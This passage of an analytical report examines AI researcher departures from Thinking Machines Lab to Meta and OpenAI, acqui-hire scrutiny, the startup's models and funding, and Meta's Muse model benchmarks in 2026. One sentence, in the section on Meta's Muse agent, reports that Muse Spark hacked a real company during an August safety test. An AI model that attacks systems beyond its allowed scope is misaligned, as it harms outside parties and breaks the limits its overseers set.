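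Officials suspect that companies design licence-and-hire deals to stay outside this rule. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires", as Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said that some of these deals appeared to have no purpose except to avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026). Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) says that large technology companies increasingly use such deals to get scarce AI staff, especially deals that also include a licence, access to data or another commercial agreement.

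Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal also complained to both agencies in February, citing Meta's deal with Scale, Google's with the coding startup Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq. The law firm Torys (2026) warns that the startups left behind often lack the people they need to compete.

Regulators have been slower to act. In January, a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis noted that they had not yet undone any of the deals. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting such deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough. In September, the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia and Groq had used their licence to avoid a review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*.

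Antitrust agencies can challenge a deal even if the companies did not have to report it. But they would struggle to treat Meta's hires from Thinking Machines Lab as a merger, because Meta hired only a small part of the staff and the startup kept its technology and its chief executive. The FTC would have a more plausible case if Meta had hired most of the staff as a group and also licensed Tinker.

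### Would a purchase have kept them?

If Murati had sold the company in 2025, Gross and the others would have been working for Meta sooner, but they might not have stayed long. J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* (2018) used US Census Bureau records to compare the staff of high-tech startups bought by larger companies with similar people whom the buyers had hired in the ordinary way. In the first year, 33% of the acquired staff left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. At those rates, the buyer of a 50-person startup, roughly the size of Murati's in the summer of 2025, would lose 16 or 17 of the staff within a year, compared with six if it had hired them in the ordinary way.

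Kim's explanation is that acquired staff, unlike ordinary recruits, usually do not choose their new employer. The acquired staff who seemed to prefer working at startups were the most likely to leave, and those who left were more likely than ordinary hires to start their own companies. Many of Murati's staff had left much larger companies to join her, so a sale to Meta might well have prompted some of them to leave.

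Kim's study predates the present market for AI researchers, and Meta could have offered people far larger share awards to stay than most of the buyers in the study would have. Hiring individuals at least selects those who are willing to come, but it does not guarantee that they will stay, as Meta found with Tulloch.

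## How much of its founding team did Thinking Machines Lab lose, and how did it fare?

By mid-May 2026, 13 of the 42 people on Thinking Machines Lab's founding team had left, a little under a third. Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) takes these figures from LinkedIn profiles and conversations with four sources. Meta had hired seven of the 13, OpenAI five and Elon Musk's xAI one. Meanwhile the company had grown from about 30 employees to more than 150.

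### Who left, and for where

The names of 11 of the 13 are public. The table lists the first company each person joined after leaving, because some have moved again. Luke Metz, for instance, has since gone from OpenAI to Meta.

| First destination | Business Insider's count | Known names |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7 | Andrew Tulloch, Christian Gibson, Noah Shpak, Joshua Gross, Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu |
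| OpenAI | 5 | Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz, Jolene Parish |
| xAI | 1 | Devendra Chaplot |

One of the founding members Meta hired and one of the five OpenAI hired are unnamed. Kahn and Goldman reported in January that two more researchers were leaving the startup, Lia Guy for OpenAI and Ian O'Connell for a destination they did not name. If both belonged to the founding team, Guy would complete OpenAI's five and O'Connell could be Meta's unnamed recruit, but this is a guess because Kahn and Goldman describe them only as researchers. *Meta has now poached five founding members from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (Drecksler, 2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, reports that OpenAI had hired a "top cybersecurity employee" by 16 April, who may be Parish.

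Even by the full count, 13 of the 42 founding team members left, fewer than the 22 needed to support The Next Web's claim that Murati had lost most of her original team. The claim fails for smaller groups too. The startup named 29 people at its launch and presumably added others to the founding team as they joined. Even if all 13 leavers were among those 29, they would make up only 45% of them. Half of the six cofounders left, while Murati, John Schulman and Lilian Weng were still there in May.

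The losses were still heavy. Losing 31% of a group in fifteen months works out to about 26% a year at a constant rate. That is more than double the rate in J. Daniel Kim's study of acquired startups, which found that 12% of ordinary recruits at large companies left in their first year. The 13 also included the chief technology officer and an engineer who had helped build the company's only product, so the headcount probably understates the damage.

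Tulloch left in October 2025, and Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left in January 2026. At least six more departures became known between February and April. One reason for the timing, according to Business Insider's sources, was the startup's one-year vesting cliff, which meant that founding members who started at its launch received their first shares in February 2026. The cliff does not obviously explain the January departures, which came a month too early, though those three may have started before the public launch.

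Pay was the other main reason. One person who left told Business Insider that some offers to founding members reached hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, far above the seven-figure packages TechCrunch described as usual. The person had compared notes with colleagues, so this is better evidence than a rival's claim about what Meta pays, but it does not show who received such an offer.

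Murati's company was trying to keep its employees, and in March it advertised a job, with a base salary of $250,000 to $425,000, for someone to redesign how it awards shares. Dan Walter, a pay consultant, told Business Insider that some in the field now want employees to wait five years instead of one before they receive any shares. That would keep early employees longer, but few engineers with an offer from Meta would accept the risk of working for nearly five years and leaving with none.

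### The break of January 2026

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had all worked with Murati at OpenAI, and within a year of the startup's launch all three were unhappy with its direction. The New York Times story that Infinity Compliance reposted says the company lagged its rivals in releasing products and was struggling to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. On 12 January, Schoenholz asked Murati to meet with the three of them. Two days later she fired Zoph, who had been talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, since October.

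Murati announced on X that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would replace him as chief technology officer. She did not mention Metz or Schoenholz. TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders* reports that Fidji Simo of OpenAI posted 58 minutes later, welcoming all three back and saying the hires had been "in the works for several weeks".

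The two companies then gave different accounts of the dismissal. Kahn and Goldman, citing the publication Core Memory, report that Murati told her staff she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". A source told Wired, in *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, that the startup's leaders believed Zoph had committed serious misconduct in 2025, that this had broken Murati's trust, and that she fired him before she knew he was going to OpenAI. A later Wired article, excerpted by Briefly, reports the allegation that Murati had raised with Zoph in the summer of 2025, which was that he had a relationship with a colleague in another department who held a leadership role and has since left.

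According to a memo Simo sent to OpenAI staff, Zoph told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo knew of the allegation of unethical conduct and wrote that OpenAI did not share the concern.

The timelines conflict less than they seem to. Zoph could have told Murati on Monday that he might leave without saying where he would go. If so, when she fired him, she knew he was thinking of leaving but not that OpenAI had already agreed to hire him. Simo's post came 58 minutes after Murati's, too soon for OpenAI to have recruited three senior people in between, which is good evidence that it had arranged the hires in advance.

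It is much harder to tell why Murati fired Zoph. The misconduct allegation comes from unnamed sources on the startup's side, and Kahn and Goldman got no on-the-record response from Zoph or either company. Each company had a reason to prefer its own version, since Murati would rather have dismissed her chief technology officer than lost him to a rival, and Simo had to defend a hire to her own employees. Murati could also have acted on both an old grievance and the news that Zoph was looking elsewhere.

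A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to damage the startup's fundraising by hiring its best-known people. Nobody at OpenAI has said so. The startup was already having trouble raising money before the three left, so their departures cannot fully explain why it failed to get its $50 billion valuation, though they probably didn't help. Kahn and Goldman also noted that Zoph would report to Simo, who ran products, instead of to OpenAI's head of research. They took this as a possible sign that the three wanted to build products sooner than Murati's company would let them.

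### The people it hired

Thinking Machines Lab hired far more people than it lost, many of them from Meta. TechCrunch reviewed LinkedIn profiles for *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* and found that Meta appeared to be the largest single source of the startup's recent research hires. Chintala had spent 11 years at Meta. Piotr Dollár had coauthored Segment Anything, a well-known model that picks out objects in an image. Weiyao Wang had worked on a related system for three-dimensional images, and Andrea Madotto had worked at FAIR, Meta's long-term research laboratory, on models that handle both text and images. James Sun had spent nearly nine years at Meta, where he trained language models.

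Kenneth Li and Kenny Yu also came from Meta. Yu had belonged to TBD Lab, the team Meta created to build its large language models and catch up with its rivals. These seven hires equal the number of founding members who left for Meta, but that is a coincidence, because both counts include only people named in the news and neither company has published a full list.

Others came from elsewhere. Neal Wu, a founding member of the coding startup Cognition, had won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Liliang Ren had trained code-writing models at Microsoft, and Erik Wijmans had worked at Apple. The Information has since reported that Meta and Thinking Machines Lab were both hiring from SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, after more than 50 people left it. Carina Hong, who runs the mathematics startup Axiom Math, told Business Insider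 that Thinking Machines Lab had tried harder than any other company to hire her researchers.

Out-of-date LinkedIn profiles are a problem for this review too. On the day OpenAI announced that it had hired Schoenholz, his profile still listed Thinking Machines Lab as his employer. The review is also more likely to miss people who joined and soon left than those who stayed, because a reporter usually starts from a company's current staff. TechCrunch did not publish its totals, so "more than any other employer" could mean half of the new researchers or a tenth of them.

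The growth in headcount is clearer. Drecksler put the staff at about 130 in mid-April, TechCrunch at about 140 a week later, and Business Insider's source at over 150 in mid-May. The company had about 100 employees in January, so in four months it replaced everyone who left and added roughly 50 more people. In May the 29 remaining founding members made up about 19% of the staff. Hiring did much more than the departures to make the founding team a minority, since the team would have made up only about 26% of the staff if the 13 who left had stayed and the company had hired the same newcomers.

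A new hire does not necessarily make up for a departure. Dollár and Chintala were probably better known in the field than most of those who left, but an engineer who had built Tinker, the startup's fine-tuning service, knew its faults better than any newcomer could. A company that doubles in size in a few months also needs its experienced staff to train new hires.

### Computing power

On 10 March 2026, while Gross was moving to Meta, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a partnership with Nvidia. The startup would install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI computers, over several years. AI companies measure their computing capacity in electrical power, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia also made an investment that the startup called significant, but neither company disclosed the amount.

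The companies aimed to begin installing the machines early in 2027, so the deal did not help with the models the startup released in 2026. The startup's April cloud deal with Google could help sooner. TechCrunch described Murati's company as one of the first startups to run on Nvidia's GB300 chips.

Kahn and Goldman had suggested in January that a shortage of chips might be driving researchers away from young labs. That explanation would fit Thinking Machines Lab less well after these two deals. However, researchers could not use the chips until they were delivered, and the startup still had to pay for a gigawatt of them. The deal with Nvidia also made the startup dependent on Nvidia for chips, while Nvidia now owned some of its shares and had an interest in selling it more.

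### From no models to a family of them

Tinker was the startup's only product when the April hires became news. On 11 May it announced a new kind of model that could hold a conversation in real time, cope with interruptions and translate as people spoke, with a wider release planned for later in the year. Ten days later, Puck's *The $2B Mira Murati Mystery* (2026) still said the company had "little to show for all that promise and capital". Dina's *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026) reports that Murati demonstrated the models in June, in her first public appearance in 18 months. She also argued there that AI had too few structural checks.

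Puck's judgement was soon out of date. On 15 July, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a large language model with 975 billion parameters, under the Apache licence, which lets anyone download, change and sell the model. According to AI Engineer's *Frontier Feud* (2025), a conference page that the organisers have updated since the event, Inkling accepts text, images and audio, and users can choose how much it reasons before it answers.

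Few people could run Inkling themselves. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 1.95 trillion bytes, enough to fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running it takes more memory. Most customers would have to rent the machines, and the startup could rent them out through Tinker, so it gave up less by releasing the model for free than it appears. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted Inkling was not the best model available and had built it for firms to fine-tune.

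Journalists at the time ranked Inkling as the strongest open-weight model from outside China, ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron but behind several Chinese models, including those of DeepSeek and Z.ai. Thinking Machines based Inkling's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them) on DeepSeek-V3. In the later stages of training, it also used text generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

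Murati's company could start from an architecture that DeepSeek had already tested and described, so it had less need for people who had designed one for a large model before. Its engineers still had to make the training run work on their own machines, where experience matters more. It is also unclear how much Gross, Zoph and the others had contributed to Inkling before they left.

Three more models followed in 2026:

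- **Inkling Small**, on 31 July, had 276 billion parameters, 28% as many as the original, and performed about as well. The company made it by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
- **Inkling 2 Small** came out on 5 November. It had 594 billion parameters, so "small" now meant something twice the size. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a brief that a language model wrote, says its training included nine days of reinforcement learning and that the company would publish the weights a week later.
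- **Inkling 2 Mini**, later in November, could run on a laptop and rivalled much larger models on tests of programming and tool use. It is a looped transformer, a model that passes its data through the same layers several times. Reusing layers gives it more computation without adding parameters, which saves memory but not time.

The startup had gone from no models of its own to four in under five months.

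### The money

DoNews reports that Murati's late 2025 talks about a $50 billion valuation collapsed, but gives no reason. In September 2026 The Information reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Accel, an existing investor, likely to lead the round. Most outlets repeated the lowest figure for the size of the raise, $1 billion, but *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) says the company was discussing $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half.

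In early November, DoNews reported that the startup had announced a $5 billion round at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money. Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, a Russian report published the same day, described the company as still preparing the round. No one had reported by early December that the round had closed, so the $40 billion valuation was still under negotiation.

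On those terms the company would be worth $45 billion including the new cash, and the new investors would own about 11% of it, compared with the roughly 17% that investors received in July 2025. Existing shares would be worth somewhat less than 3.3 times their July 2025 value, because the company has since issued new shares to Nvidia and presumably to its staff. Someone who left in March with a quarter of their shares would have given up a lot of money by forfeiting the rest.

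Nvidia's role makes the price harder to interpret. An investor with no other interest in the company would pay $40 billion only if it believed the shares were worth that much, but Nvidia also sells the startup its chips and could accept a higher price to keep a customer growing. Nvidia might now be more careful. Jensen Huang, who signed the March partnership as chief executive, has since left the post, and *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that AI startups expect less money from the company, which put $189 billion into AI in 2026.

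Although the company had lost nearly a third of its founding team, investors were discussing a valuation more than three times its last one. They thought either that the people who left were replaceable or that the models, chips and new staff made up for their loss.

### What does losing an early employee cost a startup?

The company might have done better if nobody had left, so its progress does not show that the departures were harmless. Comparing startups that lost people with startups that did not is a poor way to measure the effect of departures, because people often resign when a company is already in trouble, and the trouble may be what caused them to leave.

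Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, got around this by studying deaths. They used government records that link workers to their employers across all US startups, and looked for people who had died prematurely. A death of this kind usually has nothing to do with how the company is doing. If startups that lost someone this way then grew more slowly than similar ones that did not, the loss itself was probably the cause. Suppose that the first group averaged 17 employees after five years and the second 20. The researchers could put the missing three down to the death. (These figures are invented to show the method.)

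Choi and colleagues defined early joiners as employees who were not founders but worked at the company in its first year. Losing one made a startup much smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the effect lasted at least ten years. A founder's death was more likely to close the company, but among startups that survived, losing an early joiner reduced their size by about as much as losing a founder. A later hire's death had only a small, temporary effect. An October 2023 version of the study found lasting harm to revenue as well as employment.

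They attribute the difference to what they call organisation capital, the knowledge of how a particular company works. An early employee helps decide how people divide the work, which tools they use and whom they hire next. Much of this is never written down, so a newcomer who is just as good an engineer may still not know why the company does things as it does.

Of the 13 people who left Thinking Machines Lab, three were cofounders and the other ten were early joiners in this sense. The study is therefore a good reason to take the losses seriously, including those of engineers the press barely mentioned. But some of the replacements were early joiners too. Chintala and Madotto both arrived before the company was a year old, so they had time to learn how it worked and to shape it before the departures of early 2026.

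Most US startups are also very different from Murati's. Many are restaurants, shops and building firms with a handful of staff, where one death can remove a fifth of the workforce and the owner has little money to hire a replacement. Thinking Machines Lab had 42 people on its founding team and $2 billion, so losing one engineer would probably harm it less than a death harmed the average startup in the study. But it lost 13, several within weeks of one another, and Choi and colleagues' comparison of single deaths cannot show how such losses add up.

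A resignation differs from a death in other ways too. Someone who resigns can give notice, explain unfinished work and perhaps answer a question later. The company gets back any unvested shares and can offer them to someone else. But an engineer who goes to Meta or OpenAI makes a competitor stronger and may encourage former colleagues to follow. In January, three people who had worked closely together left at once, and probably none of them spent much time on a handover.

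Choi and colleagues measured size and revenue over a decade to study how losing early staff affects a company. Thinking Machines Lab's headcount grew about fivefold in its first fifteen months, but we can't observe how much larger it would have become if it had kept its early staff. Revenue would be a better measure than headcount of whether the new staff are as productive as the old, but the company has not published it.

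## What did Meta gain from the hires?

Meta's models improved a great deal in 2026. In October an independent tester ranked its newest model joint second in the world. Two weeks later, when the tests changed, it was no longer in the top five. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the people Meta hired from Thinking Machines Lab. Several of them arrived too late to do much for the first of these models, and Andrew Tulloch, the best known, left in September.

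### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The company Artificial Analysis combines the results of several AI model tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Meta let the company test Muse Spark before releasing it on 8 April. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the model 52 points, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13 a year earlier. The comparison somewhat exaggerates Meta's progress, because Muse Spark works through a problem in writing before it answers and the Llama 4 models did not.

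Muse Spark was good at questions about images. It was also concise, using 58 million tokens to complete the tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million. It was weaker at agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. On a test of office tasks with chess-style ratings, Muse Spark scored 1,427 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, judges would prefer Muse Spark's work over GPT-5.4's about one time in five. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta presented the model as proof that its redesigned architecture worked and said it would build larger models the same way.

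The table shows the main language models that Meta released in 2026.

| Model | Released | Weights | Score at launch | Standing at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed | 52 | Fourth |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed | 51 | 9 points behind Claude Fable 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed | 57 | Fifth on a test of office tasks |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open | 35 | 3 points behind Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which is slightly smaller |
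| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed | 62 | 4 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed | 56 | 2 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

The scores in one row can't be compared with those in another, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing its tests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the original Muse Spark only 43 on the version in use by July, so the new model's 51 was a gain of eight points rather than a loss of one. The autumn changes were larger. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, which the company updates as its tests change, now gives the same model 37. The median for models at similar prices is 44.

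Meta's distance from the leader is a better guide, and it fell from nine points in July to four in September and two in October. Much of the improvement was in agentic work, the first model's weak point. On a newer version of the office-task test, Muse Spark 1.1 had a rating of 1,371 in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its successor 1,631 in August, and Artificial Analysis' launch review, *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), reports 1,754 for a version of the next model that only Meta's partners could use. People seemed to like the models too. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 came sixth on Text Arena, where users choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

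In October, Meta released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, two points below another Anthropic model, and three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That ranking lasted two weeks, until Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a fifth version of the index on 27 October. Sixty percent of the index now depends on questions or answers that are not public, which makes it harder for companies to prepare a model for the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50 points. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored at most 50, which put it at least seven points behind GPT-6 Astra.

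Meta may have trained its models on tasks that resembled the old tests, or the new version may give more weight to things the models do less well. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro also fell further behind the leader, from three points to 12. Muse Wonder Full still came first on one of the nine tests, which covers work with professional documents, but that test counts for only 5% of the total.

Meta's rivals then moved further ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second until OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it on 17 November. Meta's best model was therefore behind models from at least three other companies.

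Meta also launched Muse, an agent for the general public, on 8 September. It can write code and operate a computer, according to *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* (Pearl, 2026). With the user's permission, it also sends emails and shops online. These abilities carry risks. Muse Spark hacked a real company during a safety test in August, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. The same article reports that Meta pays Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year to rent AI models, so its own models evidently did not meet all its needs.

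### Which models are open?

When Albergotti reported Tulloch's exit, he called Muse a family of open-source models. Of the models in the table, only Muse Glimmer fits that description. With 30 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, and Meta released it under the same Apache licence as Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls it Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4. Albergotti may have been thinking of this model, since it came out a month before his report.

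Muse Glimmer scored 22 points lower than the closed Muse Spark 1.2, so Meta was giving away a much weaker model than the one it sold. Outside researchers cannot download the main models to study how Meta built them, which makes it harder to tell what the hires contributed.

### What could the recruits have affected?

Joshua Gross joined Meta in March, between eight days and five and a half weeks before it released Muse Spark. Meta had presumably finished the main training and much of the testing by the time he arrived. He might have helped keep the model running reliably for users, but probably did little else for it. Tulloch had been at Meta for about six months, long enough to contribute a good deal. Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak had been there for about two months.

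Gross may have contributed more to the later models. He had been at Meta for about four months when Muse Spark 1.1 came out, and about seven when Muse Wonder did. Companies often use reinforcement learning to improve agentic work, and Gross had built a service that customers used for this. He could therefore have played a part in their improvement in agentic work, but so could many others in a division of about 3,000 people, and nobody has reported what his teams work on.

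If Yinghai Lu works on inference, Lu's influence would show mainly in speed and cost. Muse Spark 1.3 cost 55 cents per task, less than any other model that scored 59 or more in September. But a low price is poor evidence of efficient engineering, because Meta could be selling at a loss to attract customers.

Speed is better evidence. In later tests at its highest setting, Muse Spark 1.3 wrote 123 million tokens, 1.9 times the median for similarly priced models, but took only 1.2 times as long per task, so it wrote roughly one and a half times as fast as a typical competitor. Good inference engineering could explain this speed, but so could a smaller model or more chips, and Meta has not disclosed the model's size.

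Meta's explanation for one of Muse Wonder's improvements has little to do with Tinker's specialty. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks representing the work its researchers concentrated on in post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning, and on tasks they had not trained for. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than they would have expected from its score on the familiar ones.

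The researchers attribute this to a larger and stronger base model, the model before post-training. Meta chose both sets of tasks, so the result is not independent. If they are right, an important part of the gain came from the initial training, which Meta did at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre. Tinker's engineers had specialised in post-training.

Meta credits Muse Wonder to "teams across Meta", which does not identify anyone's contribution. A list of contributors would show who took part, but not how much difference each person made.

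### Who stayed and who left

Tulloch told colleagues on Wednesday 9 September that he was leaving, about eleven months after he joined. Albergotti's source said Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched the Muse agent, which it did on 8 September. Albergotti could not establish why he left. According to 凤凰网's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Tulloch did not tell colleagues where he was going, and Meta declined to comment.

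About two weeks earlier, Meta had hired Luke Metz, another of Murati's cofounders, who had returned to OpenAI in January. He started at Meta in the last week of August and reports to Alexandr Wang, according to Fried. Nobody has reported his pay or what he will work on. Metz left OpenAI for Murati's startup in 2024, so his three moves between leading labs took longer than the eight months The Next Web reported.

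Like Meta, OpenAI had trouble keeping Thinking Machines founding members. Barret Zoph also left OpenAI in August, and went to Google. He and Metz had each stayed about seven months, less time than Tulloch spent at Meta.

It is unclear whether Gross, Lu, Gibson, Shpak, Mark Jen and Tianyi Zhang are all still at Meta. Neither 凤凰网 nor Pearl mentions any of them when reporting Tulloch's exit, but that is weak evidence that they stayed, because reporters paid little attention when some of them arrived and could easily miss them leaving.

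### How unusual are short stays?

Retention is the share of a group of employees who are still at a company after a given time. The Next Web reports retention of 67% for OpenAI's researchers and 78% for Google DeepMind's, but gives no figure for Meta and does not state the period. OpenAI's figure would mean it was losing a third of its researchers a year if the period was one year, but about 18% a year if it was two. Retention also depends on whether the group includes all researchers or only recent recruits, who are usually more likely to leave.

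It is too early to calculate a useful rate for the seven people Meta hired from Murati's founding team. The names of six are public: Tulloch, Gibson, Shpak, Gross, Jen and Lu. (Zhang was not on the founding team.) Of these, only Tulloch seems to have joined early enough to complete a year by December 2026, and he left about a month before completing one. Gibson and Shpak will not reach a year until February 2027, and Gross will not until March.

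As a rough comparison, J. Daniel Kim found that 12% of ordinary recruits leave within their first year, which would be about one of the seven. Meta has therefore done no worse than an ordinary employer if only Tulloch has left, but much worse if two or three others have also left without anyone reporting it.

### Layoffs and other departures

While Meta was hiring these engineers, it was planning to lay off about 8,000 people, starting on 20 May. The cuts could have paid for only a little of the company's AI work, although The Next Web describes them as a way to fund it. If each job cost Meta $300,000 a year, cutting 8,000 would save $2.4 billion, about 2% of what the company planned to spend in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived equipment.

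Meta also lost people who knew its AI work well. Manohar Paluri announced in September that he was leaving after 14 years. He had held leadership roles in the organisation that built Llama and, more recently, in Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Indian American AI executive leaves Meta to co-found drug discovery startup* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that he became chief technology officer of Warp Sciences, which raised $215 million to make and test molecules for drug companies. The article does not connect his decision to the new recruits or their pay. Yann LeCun's departure the year before was more clearly linked to Wang's arrival.

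### Was it worth the money?

The argument that hiring helped Meta catch up is fairly strong for the recruiting campaign as a whole. Meta began rebuilding its AI work around August 2025, after hiring researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere that summer, and about eight months later it had one of the five best models on the index. The company already had money, chips and thousands of AI staff when it released Llama 4, so new people and new management probably made much of the difference. For most of those eight months, Tulloch worked in the group that builds the language models. The argument is much weaker for Gross, Jen, Lu and Zhang, who joined after Meta had done most of the rebuilding.

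The opposite view is that Meta paid very high prices for people who soon left. Nobody has published what it paid the seven founding members. If each had received $100 million over four years, far above the usual seven-figure packages, the seven would have cost $175 million a year. That is only 0.4% of the $43.6 billion in free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) that Meta reported for 2025. Saving Meta even 0.2% of its planned spending on equipment would more than cover their pay. But engineers need time to find such savings, and someone who leaves after eleven months may not finish the work.

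The cost of a short stay also depends on vesting. If Tulloch's shares vested every three months over four years, like Meta's ordinary awards, he would have received only three of the 16 instalments. If they vested immediately, as some researchers' shares did, he may have left with pay that Meta had meant to cover several years, unless his contract required him to return some of it.
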